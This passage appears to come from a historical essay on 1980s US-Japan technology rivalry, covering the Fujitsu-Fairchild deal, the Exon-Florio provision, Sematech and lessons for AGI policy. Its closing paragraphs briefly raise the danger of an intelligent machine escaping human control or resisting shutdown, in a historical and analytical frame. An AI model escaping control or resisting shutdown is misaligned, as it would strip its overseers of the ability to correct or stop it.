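The opponents had no legal power to stop the sale, so they raised antitrust questions to delay it. One of them later admitted there had probably never been an antitrust problem. In March 1987 Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige attacked the deal over breakfast with reporters, and five days later Fujitsu withdrew. National Semiconductor, whose chief executive had publicly objected to the sale, then bought Fairchild for about half of what Fujitsu had offered.

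This is the clearest case from the 1980s of a few people changing an outcome. Most of the agencies involved favored the sale or had no strong view, and a less combative commerce secretary might have allowed it.

In 1988 Congress gave presidents the power that Baldrige had lacked. The Exon-Florio provision lets a president block a foreign takeover that threatens to impair national security (Jackson 2013, *The Exon-Florio National Security Test for Foreign Investment*). One of its sponsors, Senator J. James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, had written to urge officials to act on Fairchild.

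Congress created the power during a dispute with Japan, but presidents found it most useful against China. George H. W. Bush, the first president to use it, made a Chinese company give up an American maker of aircraft parts in 1990. In 2017 President Trump blocked a Chinese investment firm from buying Lattice Semiconductor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2018). In 2020 he used the power again to order ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business.

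### Secure supply for the Pentagon

The Pentagon stayed neutral in the trade dispute, partly because some of its officials liked buying cheap Japanese parts. It worried more about depending on foreign factories. In February 1987 the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, published a report on the military's dependence on foreign chips. William Spencer, who later ran the chip consortium Sematech, told the National Academies that this concern about secure supply had contributed to Sematech's creation.

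Sematech brought together fourteen American chip companies to improve manufacturing methods. The Pentagon released its first $100 million in May 1988 and planned to pay the same amount in each of the next four years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Defense Dept. Hands Over $100 Million to Sematech* (1988). The companies were to match the public money.

The money came from the defense budget, but Sematech's official oversight body, the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, described the program's purpose in *A Report to Congress* as promoting "national commercial objectives." Many Republicans disliked industrial policy, in which the government helps chosen industries, but a program to secure military supplies was probably easier for them to accept.

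### How the alarm ended

The fear of Japanese AI faded first, mainly because both countries' projects disappointed. DARPA gradually gave up on thinking machines and turned to faster computers for science. MITI's project ended without producing a computer that companies wanted to buy. Roland and Shiman found that America's lead over Japan in AI and software grew during the decade, though they credit Strategic Computing only partly for this.

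The American chip industry recovered. The council overseeing Sematech reported new strength among chip makers in 1989, when Japan's economy was still booming, so Japan's later slump cannot have started the recovery. American companies had moved from memory chips to more profitable products such as microprocessors, and South Korean companies were beginning to take memory sales from the Japanese.

It is hard to say how much Washington's measures helped. Foreign companies' share of Japan's chip market reached 20.2 percent at the end of 1992, but the price floor had also enriched their Japanese competitors. By 1997 Sematech was operating without annual federal funding, according to DARPA's *SEMATECH*.

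Opposition to the measures also grew before Japan slowed. In 1989 IBM, Hewlett-Packard and another computer maker founded a group to fight the chip agreement, and in 1991 they got its price provisions removed. In April 1990 DARPA lost its director, Craig Fields, after he used agency money to support an American company that was courting Japanese investors. The Bush White House thought government should not pick winners.

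The broader fear of Japan lasted longer. The Clinton administration took office in 1993 promising to set import targets for more Japanese industries. Japan's stock and land prices had collapsed at the start of the decade, and the long stagnation that followed probably did more than any American policy to end that fear.

### A rival that was also an ally

Japan had defenders inside the American government because it was an ally. It hosted American bases, and the Reagan administration wanted its technology for missile defense. The National Security Council opposed trade action against Japan in the 1980s, but in 2022 it led the campaign for chip controls on China.

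In the 1980s Washington's main economic rival was Japan and its main military rival was the Soviet Union. Bryen complained, among other things, that Japan had let sensitive American technology leak to the Soviets. China is both an economic and a military rival, which helps explain why the coalition against it has been broader and has lasted longer. It also suggests that slower growth, which ended the alarm about Japan, would not end the alarm about China, because the military rivalry would remain.

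The remedies differed for the same reason. Washington pressed Japan to buy more American chips, but in 2022 it stopped companies from selling China the best ones. Someone who knew only the dispute with Japan could have predicted the research money, tariffs and reviews of foreign takeovers, but probably not the export controls. Those look more like the Cold War limits on exports to the Soviet Union. In 2025 Trump's advisers proposed measuring success by market share, which is closer to the thinking behind the 1986 agreement with Japan.

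### What carries over to AGI

Washington was treating AI as a contest with a foreign power forty years before Congress debated AGI. It did so without a select committee on Japan, researchers at CSET or lobbyists from OpenAI. This is good evidence that people would have seen AI in general as a national rivalry even without those who promoted that view after 2017. Researchers, chip makers and the Pentagon all used Japan to argue for things they wanted for their own reasons, as very different groups have since done with China.

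The two cases are not fully independent, however, because officials used laws and habits from the first in the second. Washington also did not resist every foreign company. Nobody objected when the French company Schlumberger bought Fairchild, perhaps because Schlumberger did not compete in chips. But one critic in the Fairchild debate called the campaign against Fujitsu "sheer Japan bashing", and prejudice may have made it easier to see Japan as a threat.

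The 1980s are a much poorer guide to how Washington would treat a danger from AI itself. Nobody appears to have warned Congress at the time that an intelligent machine might escape human control. The closest anyone came was at a Senate hearing on Reagan's missile defense plan, where two Democratic senators, Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden, asked Cooper whether a president would have time to make an informed decision before an automatic system fired at Soviet missiles. Cooper called part of the argument spurious, and Biden told him he did not want the program "in the hands of a man like you".

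Outside Congress, a group called Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility warned that a software error in such a system could start a nuclear war. It also objected that Strategic Computing would lead to robots that could kill without a human decision. According to Roland and Shiman, the group's opposition raised the program's standing in the Pentagon. The group feared that people would hand decisions to unreliable machines. Nobody in the 1980s could build a capable machine that resists being shut down, so Congress never had to weigh that separate danger against the wish to beat Japan.
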